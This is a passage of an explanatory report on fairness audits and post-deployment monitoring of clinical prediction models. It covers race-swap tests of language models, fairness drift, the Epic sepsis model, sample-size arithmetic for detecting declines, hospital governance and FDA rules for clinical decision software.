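Correcting a model that fails a fairness audit can create other problems. Wang and colleagues found that technical corrections narrowed some gaps but often raised errors for other groups or reduced overall accuracy. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) tested whether adding artificial patients or giving small groups more weight made a heart-failure model fairer. The effect depended on the type of model and on how closely the patients at the new site resembled those in the training data. A corrected model therefore needs a new audit, preferably on the buyer's patients.

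The written record should let someone else repeat the audit. It should include the model's version and cutoff, the label, the source of the race data, the number of patients with the outcome in each group, and every result with its margin of error. The hospital should also record who set the limit on acceptable gaps between groups, who approved the model despite any remaining gap and why, and when it will repeat the audit once the model is in use.

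### Changing only the patient's race

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need an additional test because they can answer open questions from a written case. An auditor can give a model the same case several times, changing only the patient's stated race, and compare the answers. In one version, described in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), researchers first gave the models each case without social details, then added a single phrase, such as one saying the patient needed an interpreter, without changing the symptoms or vital signs.

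In a test of this kind published in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often sent patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, with no clinical reason for the difference. A 2025 follow-up by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, *New Model, Old Risks?*, found no improvement in GPT-5 over the older GPT-4o.

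Young and Matthews got a different result in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). They tested 17 models, some with more than one setting, on six emergency cases and 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female, which the case either stated or implied through a name. The models rated the patient's pain and decided whether to give opioids.

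After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a statistically significant difference. On the clinician's cases, average pain ratings never differed by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and some could not rule out differences of more than ten percentage points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within individual models, and all of them meant higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

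The study also shows that such a test can easily mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Leaving that rating in would have produced equal ratings without testing the models' judgment. In another comparison, one model seemed to rate most patients' pain slightly higher than white men's, but the difference came almost entirely from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, rather than the other, Todd Walsh.

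Models also sometimes give different answers to the same question. One model reversed its opioid decision in 17% of pairs when Young and Matthews repeated an identical question, and in 19% when they also changed the patient's identity. An auditor who reported only the 19% would have mistaken this inconsistency for bias.

The conflict with Omar's results may come from the different tasks, models and labels. Young and Matthews tested short cases about pain, and their commercial models were cheaper ones. Their result is good evidence that these models don't routinely underrate Black patients' pain in such cases, but it offers little evidence about triage or long, messy hospital notes.

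Tests with images have found that patient labels have small effects on models' answers. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three commercial models 705 dental X-rays with different patient labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the outlook for Black patients 0.055 of a step worse than for white patients on a five-step scale. GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients. With this many images, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, so its size matters more than its significance. GPT-5.4 also changed some answers when the race field was marked "Not stated" instead of being left out, so an auditor can't assume that an empty field is neutral.

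A model can treat every race alike and still be wrong about most patients. In both studies, the choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race did. In the pain study, the white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. When the dental X-rays had no racial labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed an impacted tooth in 85% of them and Claude in under 3%.

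Race-swap tests also cannot detect bias in a model that does not use race as an input. The cost-predicting tool that Obermeyer studied would have passed because it had no race field to change. When a formula does use race, the test only confirms the known fact that race changes the prediction. The heart-failure equation that Kumar and Rose studied gives a Black patient a lower risk of death than an otherwise identical non-Black patient, but only data on patient outcomes can show whether that difference is accurate. A swap test should therefore supplement an outcome audit, not replace it.

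### When the computer's arithmetic changes the verdict

Running the same model on different equipment can change its results slightly, because computers round numbers in different ways. Companies also run large models with less precise numbers to save money. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested whether these numerical differences could change the verdict of a fairness audit. They changed only the numerical settings, keeping the model, records, cutoff and audit code the same. Their four public datasets included hospital readmissions among patients with diabetes.

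Ordinary differences in rounding changed at most 0.065% of the decisions in any dataset and no verdicts on the tests specified in advance. Low-precision versions had larger effects. On the readmission data, one such version of a small language model changed 822 of 19,938 decisions (4.1%), though that model predicted readmission barely better than chance.

The clearest change in an audit result came from a larger model that predicted from census records whether people had jobs. At full precision, the shares of men and women it classified as employed differed by 5.7 percentage points, so it failed the audit's five-point limit. A low-precision version passed with a gap of 4.2 points, but it also classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

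This threatens audits less than it first appears to, because the margin of error for the original gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the data had never been enough to show whether the model met the limit. The same was true of every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the preset cutoffs. Still, a vendor could try several settings and report the one that passes. Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor list the acceptable settings before scoring, run the model at least twice under each, and report the range of results separately from the margin of error. A hospital should at least require an audit of the exact version it will run.

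### Who audits, and what follows a failure

Published frameworks agree on much of this process but differ on who does the work and what happens if a model fails. The 2021 playbook is for organizations that use models. In 2023 a panel convened by two federal health agencies issued five guiding principles: pursue equity at every stage, make models transparent, involve patients and communities, state fairness problems and trade-offs openly, and hold someone accountable for the results. Were and colleagues offer questions for six stages, from a model's purpose to its deployment. One question is whether the model meets a pressing need of the groups it affects. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-backed group, published voluntary guidance on using AI.

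New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a useful comparison from outside medicine, because it requires an independent auditor.

| Framework | Who audits | What they must show | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) | The organization using the model | The label matches the real goal, and equal scores mean equal need | Retrain the model or stop using it |
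| Federal panel's principles (2023) | Developers and users, with patients' involvement | Fairness problems and trade-offs are in the open | Accountability, but no set penalty |
| Were and colleagues (2025) | Anyone involved, including developers and regulators | Answers to the questions for each stage | No set consequence |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (2025) | The hospital, using information from the vendor | Someone has assessed the tool for risk and bias | The hospital decides |
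| Zhang and Chu's protocol (2026) | An auditor who chooses the settings in advance | The verdict holds under every listed setting | Audit the settings in use, or narrow the list |
| New York City hiring law | An independent auditor | Published selection rates by race and sex | No duty to drop the tool; fines for skipping the audit |

The playbook is probably the most useful starting point for a hospital, because it begins with the label and includes steps for dealing with a biased model. But the organization checks itself, often after it has paid for the model and trained its staff to use it. Under New York's law, the auditor is independent, but a bad result has no automatic consequence. A hospital can combine the strengths of both in its purchase contract by naming an outside auditor, setting the largest acceptable gap for each group, and reserving the right to cancel if the model exceeds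 that gap or the vendor can't supply enough data to measure it.

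## How is a model watched once it is in use, and who does the watching?

A fairness audit shows how well a model worked for past patients. Once the model is in use, its performance can change as patients, medical practice or data change. Researchers call this drift. Fairness drift is a change in the performance gap between groups. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiration date, though it is usually unstated.

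### Why a model that passed its audit can fail later

A model's patients can change while it is in use. Many hospitals use software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When COVID-19 reached 24 American hospitals, their patient numbers fell by 35% on average but their sepsis alerts rose by 43%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model linked to potential alert fatigue*. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

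The measurements can also change while the patients stay the same. Suppose the hospital in the example replaces the blood analyzer at one clinic, and the new machine makes patients look slightly healthier. The readmission model then flags fewer of that clinic's patients. If most of them are Black, a racial gap opens, although nobody has changed the model. A change in coding can have a similar effect. If the hospital starts recording some short stays as "observation" instead of admissions, patients will seem to have fewer earlier admissions, and their estimated risk will fall.

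Vendors also update their models. A new version may work better overall but worse for one group, so the old audit no longer applies.

### When treatment hides the outcome

The nurses phone patients to prevent the returns that the model predicts. If a call works, the patient stays home, and the prediction looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model led clinicians to treat an additional 16% of patients, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and its precision by about 65%, although the model was as good as before. A hospital that didn't correct for this effect might abandon a model because it had helped nurses prevent returns.

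This can also distort a comparison between racial groups if, for example, the model is equally good at finding Black and white patients but the calls prevent more returns among white patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would return without a call | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 80 |
| Returns that the calls prevent | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged patients who still return | 40 | 70 |
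| Unflagged patients who return | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 67% | 78% |

The hospital's program is helping Black patients much less than other patients, perhaps because their records more often have an old phone number. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would miss this and conclude that the model favors Black patients.

Ansari and colleagues discuss several remedies. A hospital could hide the scores of randomly chosen patients and test the model on them, but some of those patients would miss out on help. Their own method estimates how many outcomes the treatment prevented and adds them back. It worked in their simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can rule out unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients. In the example above, the hospital would need a separate estimate for each racial group.

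As a simpler partial check, the hospital can track the return rate among unflagged patients in each group. This works if the model affects care only through its flags, because the calls then don't change what happens to these patients. A rise could mean that the model is missing more people or that more people in the group are getting sick, and either is worth investigating.

A model can also cause harm while remaining accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer center that uses a model to reserve palliative radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond better to it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model looks at least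 as accurate as before. The same could happen to a racial group that has long received poor care, if doctors read an accurate prediction of a bad outcome as a sign that treatment is futile.

The same researchers show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes. If the nurses' calls work, fewer than 18% of the patients given an 18% risk should return. A hospital therefore needs to track patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

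### Fairness drift in eleven years of surgery

The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.74 million operations between 2013 and 2023. They trained three race-blind models on the 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter for the next ten years. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever its estimates for the whole population became less accurate.

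All three models got worse over time, but the racial gaps did not all grow. The readmission model's accuracy fell the most, but it fell about equally for Black and white patients. The pneumonia model was at first about one percentage point more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Its accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, until it was less accurate for them than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close that gap.

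The pneumonia model's specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia whom it correctly leaves unflagged, followed the same pattern. Black patients were therefore getting a growing number of false alarms relative to white patients, and an auditor tracking only sensitivity would have missed this. The calibration gap between the two groups was mostly stable until 2023. So whether a hospital detects fairness drift depends on which metrics it tracks.

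Updating a model can also have side effects. Recalibration restored the readmission model's overall accuracy but lowered its sensitivity below the 2013 level. A hospital that used such a model to choose whom to phone would miss more patients after the update unless it also lowered its cutoff. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations, than for women, which suggests that an update tuned to the whole population may mainly benefit the majority.

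This study was exploratory and made many comparisons, so it is better evidence that fairness drift happens than of how often it does. It could test for drift only in Black and white patients, because the other racial groups were too small.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known failure of a model in use is the sepsis risk score that Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of health-record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a University of Michigan study, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Epic's own tests had put the figure between 76% and 83%. The model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according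 to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly identifying patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection. Later tests elsewhere gave similar results, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the sepsis model's average at 0.65. Epic's readmission model came much closer to the company's figure, at 0.70 against 0.73, so a vendor's own tests are not always misleading.

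Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required a cutoff of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so hospitals can't safely copy each other's settings. Of the patients flagged at those cutoffs, only 13–26% had sepsis.

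Wong and colleagues also ran a fairness audit and found no racial group for which the new version did unusually badly. But their definition of sepsis counted only patients for whom doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in Black patients, those cases would not appear as misses in the audit. The alerts may also have prompted some of the orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

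This correction was slow, which shows the risk of relying on academics to monitor commercial models. The first large outside test of each version appeared about three years after its release. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model, and 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

Hospitals can test a model before it affects anyone by running it silently, calculating scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the new Epic model for five and a half months at nine hospitals in Massachusetts General Hospital's parent system. They checked its performance every week and saw no drift. Its performance score was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.88 for white patients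 and 0.90 for a combined group of multiracial, Native American and Pacific Islander patients, though the last figure rested on only 36 cases of sepsis.

### How many cases it takes to notice a fall

Suppose a model's sensitivity for a racial group falls from 80% to 70%. The number of cases a hospital needs to detect this, where a case is a patient in the group who has the outcome, is approximately:

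n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). If sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the formula gives (0.784 + 0.385)² / 0.01, or about 137 cases.

A hospital with five such cases a month would need 27 months, while a network with fifty a month would need under three. The hospital would notice a fall to 60% in about seven months, since that takes 36 cases.

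These figures are optimistic because they assume the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate both the old and the new sensitivity, it needs about 293 cases from each period. Showing that the model catches 80% of cases in one group and 70% in another also takes about 293 cases from each group.

Even large health systems can see as few as five cases a month in a small group. The 36 sepsis cases in Dutta's smallest group came from nine hospitals, at six or seven a month, so that system would need almost two years to collect 137. In the VA study, Native American patients had 11,396 operations over nearly ten years. If 2.3% of them led to pneumonia, as in the whole population, the national system saw about seven cases a quarter and would need five years to collect 137. Some audits have far fewer patients. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive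 models* describes one at Stanford with 225 patients, in which many subgroups were too small to support any conclusion.

### Pooling across hospitals

Hospitals can detect a fall in a model's sensitivity sooner if they combine their results. Suppose ten hospitals each see five cases a month and use the same model, and its sensitivity falls to 70% at all of them. A hospital working alone needs 137 cases for an 80% chance of noticing. By then, the model will have missed about 14 more patients there than it would have at its old sensitivity, or about 137 more across all ten hospitals. If the hospitals pool their counts, they reach 137 cases in under three months, with about 14 extra missed patients in total.

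Hospitals can pool their results without sharing patients' records. In the four-system Epic study, each site ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results. To calculate sensitivity, each hospital needs to report only how many patients in each racial group had the outcome and how many of those the model flagged.

However, pooled figures can hide a local failure. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% at one of ten equally sized hospitals, the pooled figure falls only to 77%. A network should therefore look both for a general decline in the pooled data and for outliers among its members. Pooling also requires hospitals to use the same version of the model, define the outcome the same way and record race in comparable categories. Models trained on local data make this harder, since ten hospitals with the new Epic sepsis model may be running ten somewhat different models.

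### A monitoring plan

Okunola explains in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that monitoring can cover a model's inputs, its scores and patients' outcomes. Inputs and scores are available immediately but may not reveal the changes that matter. Outcomes matter most but take longer to collect. The invented hospital could combine all three as follows, running every check separately for each racial group and for patients with no race on record. The thresholds are only examples.

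| Check | How often | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs and missing race entries | Weekly | Twice the usual share |
| Share of patients the model flags | Weekly | Outside the past year's range |
| Share of flagged patients the nurses reach | Monthly | Ten points below the best-served group |
| Return rate among unflagged patients | Quarterly | A quarter higher than at the audit |
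| Sensitivity and calibration near the cutoff | Quarterly, using all cases so far | A five-point change prompts a review, and a ten-point change a decision about switching off |
| Full audit, including returns to other hospitals | Yearly, and before any update | A gap above the limit set at purchase |

Too many checks will produce alarms that staff learn to ignore. Testing five measures in six groups every quarter makes 120 tests a year, enough for about six false alarms. One alternative is a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of the model's errors and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. But Ansari and colleagues point out that one method of this kind becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, because their treatment then hides more of the outcomes.

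For small groups, the hospital should review each missed case rather than wait for statistical proof. If a group has five cases a month and the model catches 80% of them, it misses about one. A clinician can read that patient's chart and work out why the score was low. Several misses with the same cause, such as records held at another clinic, would justify fixing the problem long before the hospital had the 137 cases needed for statistical proof.

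The plan should name one senior clinician, and a deputy, who can switch the model off without asking the vendor or the department that paid for it. When a change in fairness justifies doing so is still unsettled, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. Switching off the readmission model would stop calls to all the patients it finds, including the Black patients it still finds. It may be better to lower the cutoff for all patients while the hospital investigates, if the nurses have time for the extra calls. If the model is switched off, the nurses need a simple substitute, such as phoning everyone who has had another admission in the past six months.

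The hospital also has to find the patients the model missed. For this it needs a record of each patient's inputs, score and race entry, the model version and cutoff, and whether a nurse called. Without these records the search may fail, as it often did when Northwestern Medicine looked for old kidney results. If it has them, the hospital can run a corrected model on the old inputs and list the people who should have had a call. Some may still need help, and the hospital should tell those it harmed.

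### Which hospitals test their models

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive models in 2025, the year covered by the newest national survey. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system or used Epic's health records were more likely to use them, while small rural hospitals and those in the most deprived areas were less likely. The 2024 figure was 71%, but that survey covered only models that worked through the health record, so the two figures don't show a decline.

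The newest figures on testing are from 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy on their own data, 74% had tested for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after launch. Fewer hospitals ran these checks on most of their models, as the table shows.

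| Hospitals that checked all or most of their models | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals with predictive models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and mostly rural) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, which is progress if the answers are accurate. But the survey question covered bias "across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors", so a hospital could answer yes without comparing racial groups. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond. And 21% said they didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for bias, even though the survey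 was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

Independent hospitals test their models least, and many have too few patients to detect a problem alone. They would gain most from pooling data, but unlike hospitals in a large system, they have no parent organization to arrange it.

### Who watches when no regulator does

The makers of some models have duties to the FDA after a sale, but many hospital models fall outside device law. To monitor these, hospitals depend largely on their own committees, accreditors, outside testers and contracts.

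A hospital committee is in the best position to act, because it can see the patients and stop the model. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals with predictive models had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating them. But 74% named more than one responsible body, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems, or each may assume that another is checking. The committee may also be reluctant to admit that it was wrong to approve a model. The quality of its work also depends on money and staff. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews showing that even some academic medical centers lack a well-defined process for evaluating AI.

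Accreditors can push hospitals to set up such a process. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI covers bias assessment and safety event reporting. In June 2026 the commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that show they use AI responsibly, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

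The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification assesses a hospital's governance, not individual AI products. A certified hospital could still use a model that misses more Black patients. Hospitals that already test their models are probably the most likely to apply. The commission would have much more influence if it made monitoring by racial group a condition of ordinary accreditation.

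Independent testing laboratories could give hospitals a result that doesn't come from the vendor. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, describes one in which third parties provide reviews alongside the hospital's own team. The gap between Epic's figures for its first sepsis model and those reported by others is a good argument for this. But a laboratory's test before sale can't show how the model will work at a particular hospital, or whether its performance will drift. If vendors choose and pay the laboratory, it also has a reason to please them. Laboratories might be more useful as the neutral body that collects counts from many hospitals and looks for falling performance, because the pooled counts would give small hospitals the statistical power they lack.

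Contracts are the only one of these substitutes that can bind the vendor. In an industry survey reported by HIT Consultant, 41% of hospital leaders said vendors' failure to supply documents such as drift reports was an obstacle to passing an AI audit. A hospital could require the vendor to:

- report the model's performance by racial group at other hospitals, with the number of cases;
- give notice of every update and let the hospital test it before it goes live;
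- keep old versions, so that the hospital can rescore past patients;
- let the hospital share its results with other buyers and publish them;
- refund or suspend fees while the model is off because of a fairness problem.

A large health system may be able to get these terms, but a small independent hospital has much less bargaining power, especially with its health-record vendor. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their health-record vendor, and replacing a record system to get rid of one model would be prohibitively expensive. Small hospitals could negotiate together for the same monitoring terms in every contract. The vendor would then have to send comparable figures to all of them, and they could pool their cases from the first month.

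## Which clinical AI models does medical-device regulation reach?

The maker of a medical device has duties to the FDA regardless of its contract with a hospital. Device law covers most models that read medical images or warn of emergencies, but it has little effect on risk calculators, including most race-based ones. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for much of the rest.

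### When software is a medical device

A product is a device in US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, according to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). This covers software as well as hardware. The FDA judges a maker's intention mainly from labels, advertising and similar statements, so the same step counter can be a fitness gadget or, if it is marketed for tracking lung disease, a device. A formula in a medical journal is not a product, and the FDA doesn't review it even if thousands of doctors use it, but software that applies the formula can be a device.

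The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, which rarely need premarket review (FDA examination before sale). Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including pulse oximeters and most AI software. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers.

Medical devices reach the market by three main routes. A class III device usually needs premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Most AI devices use the third route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device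 less safe or effective.

Reviewing a device by its equivalence to an older one is sensible for a new version of a thermometer, but it can pass on a racial gap. Suppose an X-ray reader catches 90% of collapsed lungs in white patients and 75% in Black patients, and its maker reported only the average. A competing product with the same results would be equivalent to it, and could then serve as the predicate for a third. FDA reviewers can ask for results by group, but equivalence to an older device doesn't require equal performance across races.

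Some in the industry want even less review. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt certain software from part of the 510(k) requirement, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

### The AI devices on the market

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries as of its September 4, 2026 update, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier it had 1,451, and none of the devices uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA compiles the list from public information and doesn't claim it is complete. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* classified every device on the list through 2025 and found growth was concentrated in "image-rich diagnostic specialties".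 The list therefore consists mostly of devices that read medical images, which usually don't take race as an input but may be able to infer it from a scan.

Few of these devices have been through a randomized trial. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, John Lin and colleagues examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Only six summaries reported data from a randomized trial, or 1.6% of those that stated a study design. A maker can show that an image reader spots tumors without a randomized trial, by comparing its answers with confirmed diagnoses, but accuracy alone can't show whether patients do better when doctors use the device.

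The summaries also rarely describe the test patients. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices in 2024 and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity. Lin's team found no demographic information in 95.5% of the summaries it reviewed. Neither study covers summaries from after 2023, so newer ones may be better. A research letter in *JAMA Network Open* found "low but improving uptake" of reporting on participants' diversity in the summaries of cleared devices, according to AONL's *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy*.

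The FDA's reviewers may have seen data on race even when a device's summary omits it. The agency says its review includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. But a hospital can't see what the reviewers saw, so it usually has to ask the maker how many Black patients were in the test.

### Four criteria for leaving software out

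The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support (CDS), software that informs a clinician's decision, from the device definition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
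2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The first two concern the software's inputs. A potassium result in a patient's record is medical information, but software that turns the laboratory instrument's raw signal into that result is a device. Software that analyzes a pattern of repeated measurements is also a device. One blood glucose result is information, while the stream from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Other cases fall on a continuum between these two.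 The FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs from separate routine visits.

The FDA counts demographic facts as medical information, so a race field does not by itself make software a device. But "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, must support the relevance of any input to patient care. The kidney multiplier would have met this requirement for two decades because the standard equations included it.

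The race-based calculator might now fall under FDA oversight because the specialists' own task force has rejected it. In one of the FDA's examples, a heart-risk calculator becomes subject to oversight again when its developer adds genetic data whose relevance isn't established. A critic could make the same argument about a race term that specialists have abandoned. However, none of the FDA's examples lists race as an input, and the argument works only after specialists have rejected the term.

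The third criterion covers only software for professionals. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their families remains a device.

The fourth requires disclosure. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data well enough for doctors to judge whether it represents their own patients, including by ethnicity. It also recommends that they identify groups for which the software is untested or its performance varies widely. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because doctors can't see details of the test data such as ethnicity and breast density.

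In principle, a developer must disclose its software's use of race to stay outside device law, but this is hard to enforce. The FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and developers judge for themselves whether their software meets the criteria, though they can ask the agency for a decision. A hospital that buys an excluded tool may be the first outsider to check whether that disclosure exists.

### What changed in January 2026

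The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software had to offer a list of options to meet it, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), and critics objected that this forced developers to invent choices where guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the critics included the chairman of the Senate health committee. The 2022 guidance also treated a risk score for a specific disease as failing the criterion, so many ordinary medical calculators failed it.

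The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion, when software gives a single recommendation, only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria. At an industry town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that this includes a single risk score when one is clinically appropriate.

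Software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law. Until it does, the maker can in practice skip both premarket review and the injury reports that other device makers must file. Software that Congress excluded is not a device, and the FDA can't change that by issuing new guidance.

The four criteria did not change. Software that analyzes images or signals is still a device, as is software for urgent decisions. The FDA used to count urgency against software under both the third and fourth criteria, and now considers it only under the fourth. Enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of the third criterion, so it still doesn't cover urgent tools. For example, the FDA won't enforce device requirements against a calculator that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same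 calculator predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, it stays under oversight, because the doctor has too little time to examine the reasoning.

The FDA's explanation relies on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. Automation bias is also the best argument against the new policy, because a single number is easier to follow without thinking than a list of options, and it can hide a race adjustment that a doctor would question if it appeared as a separate step. But hospitals had used such calculators for decades without FDA clearance, so the revision mostly brings the agency's policy into line with existing practice.

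On January 7, the day after the new guidance came out, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Makers that still need authorization therefore have less official advice on what evidence to gather.

### Five tools, sorted

The table applies the FDA's reasoning to five kinds of tool. The last three classifications are judgments, because each depends on details of the product.

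| Tool | What decides the matter | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of chest X-rays | It analyzes a medical image | Device, under FDA oversight |
| Sepsis alert | It warns of a life-threatening condition | Device, under FDA oversight |
| Readmission score at discharge | It gives one score for a decision that isn't urgent | Device at most, and probably left alone |
| Race-based calculator of ten-year heart risk | It gives one score from ordinary record data | Device that the FDA leaves alone, if doctors can review its basis |
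| Chatbot for clinicians | What its maker intends it to do | Anything from excluded to fully regulated |

The image reader is the simplest case. It fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however well it explains itself.

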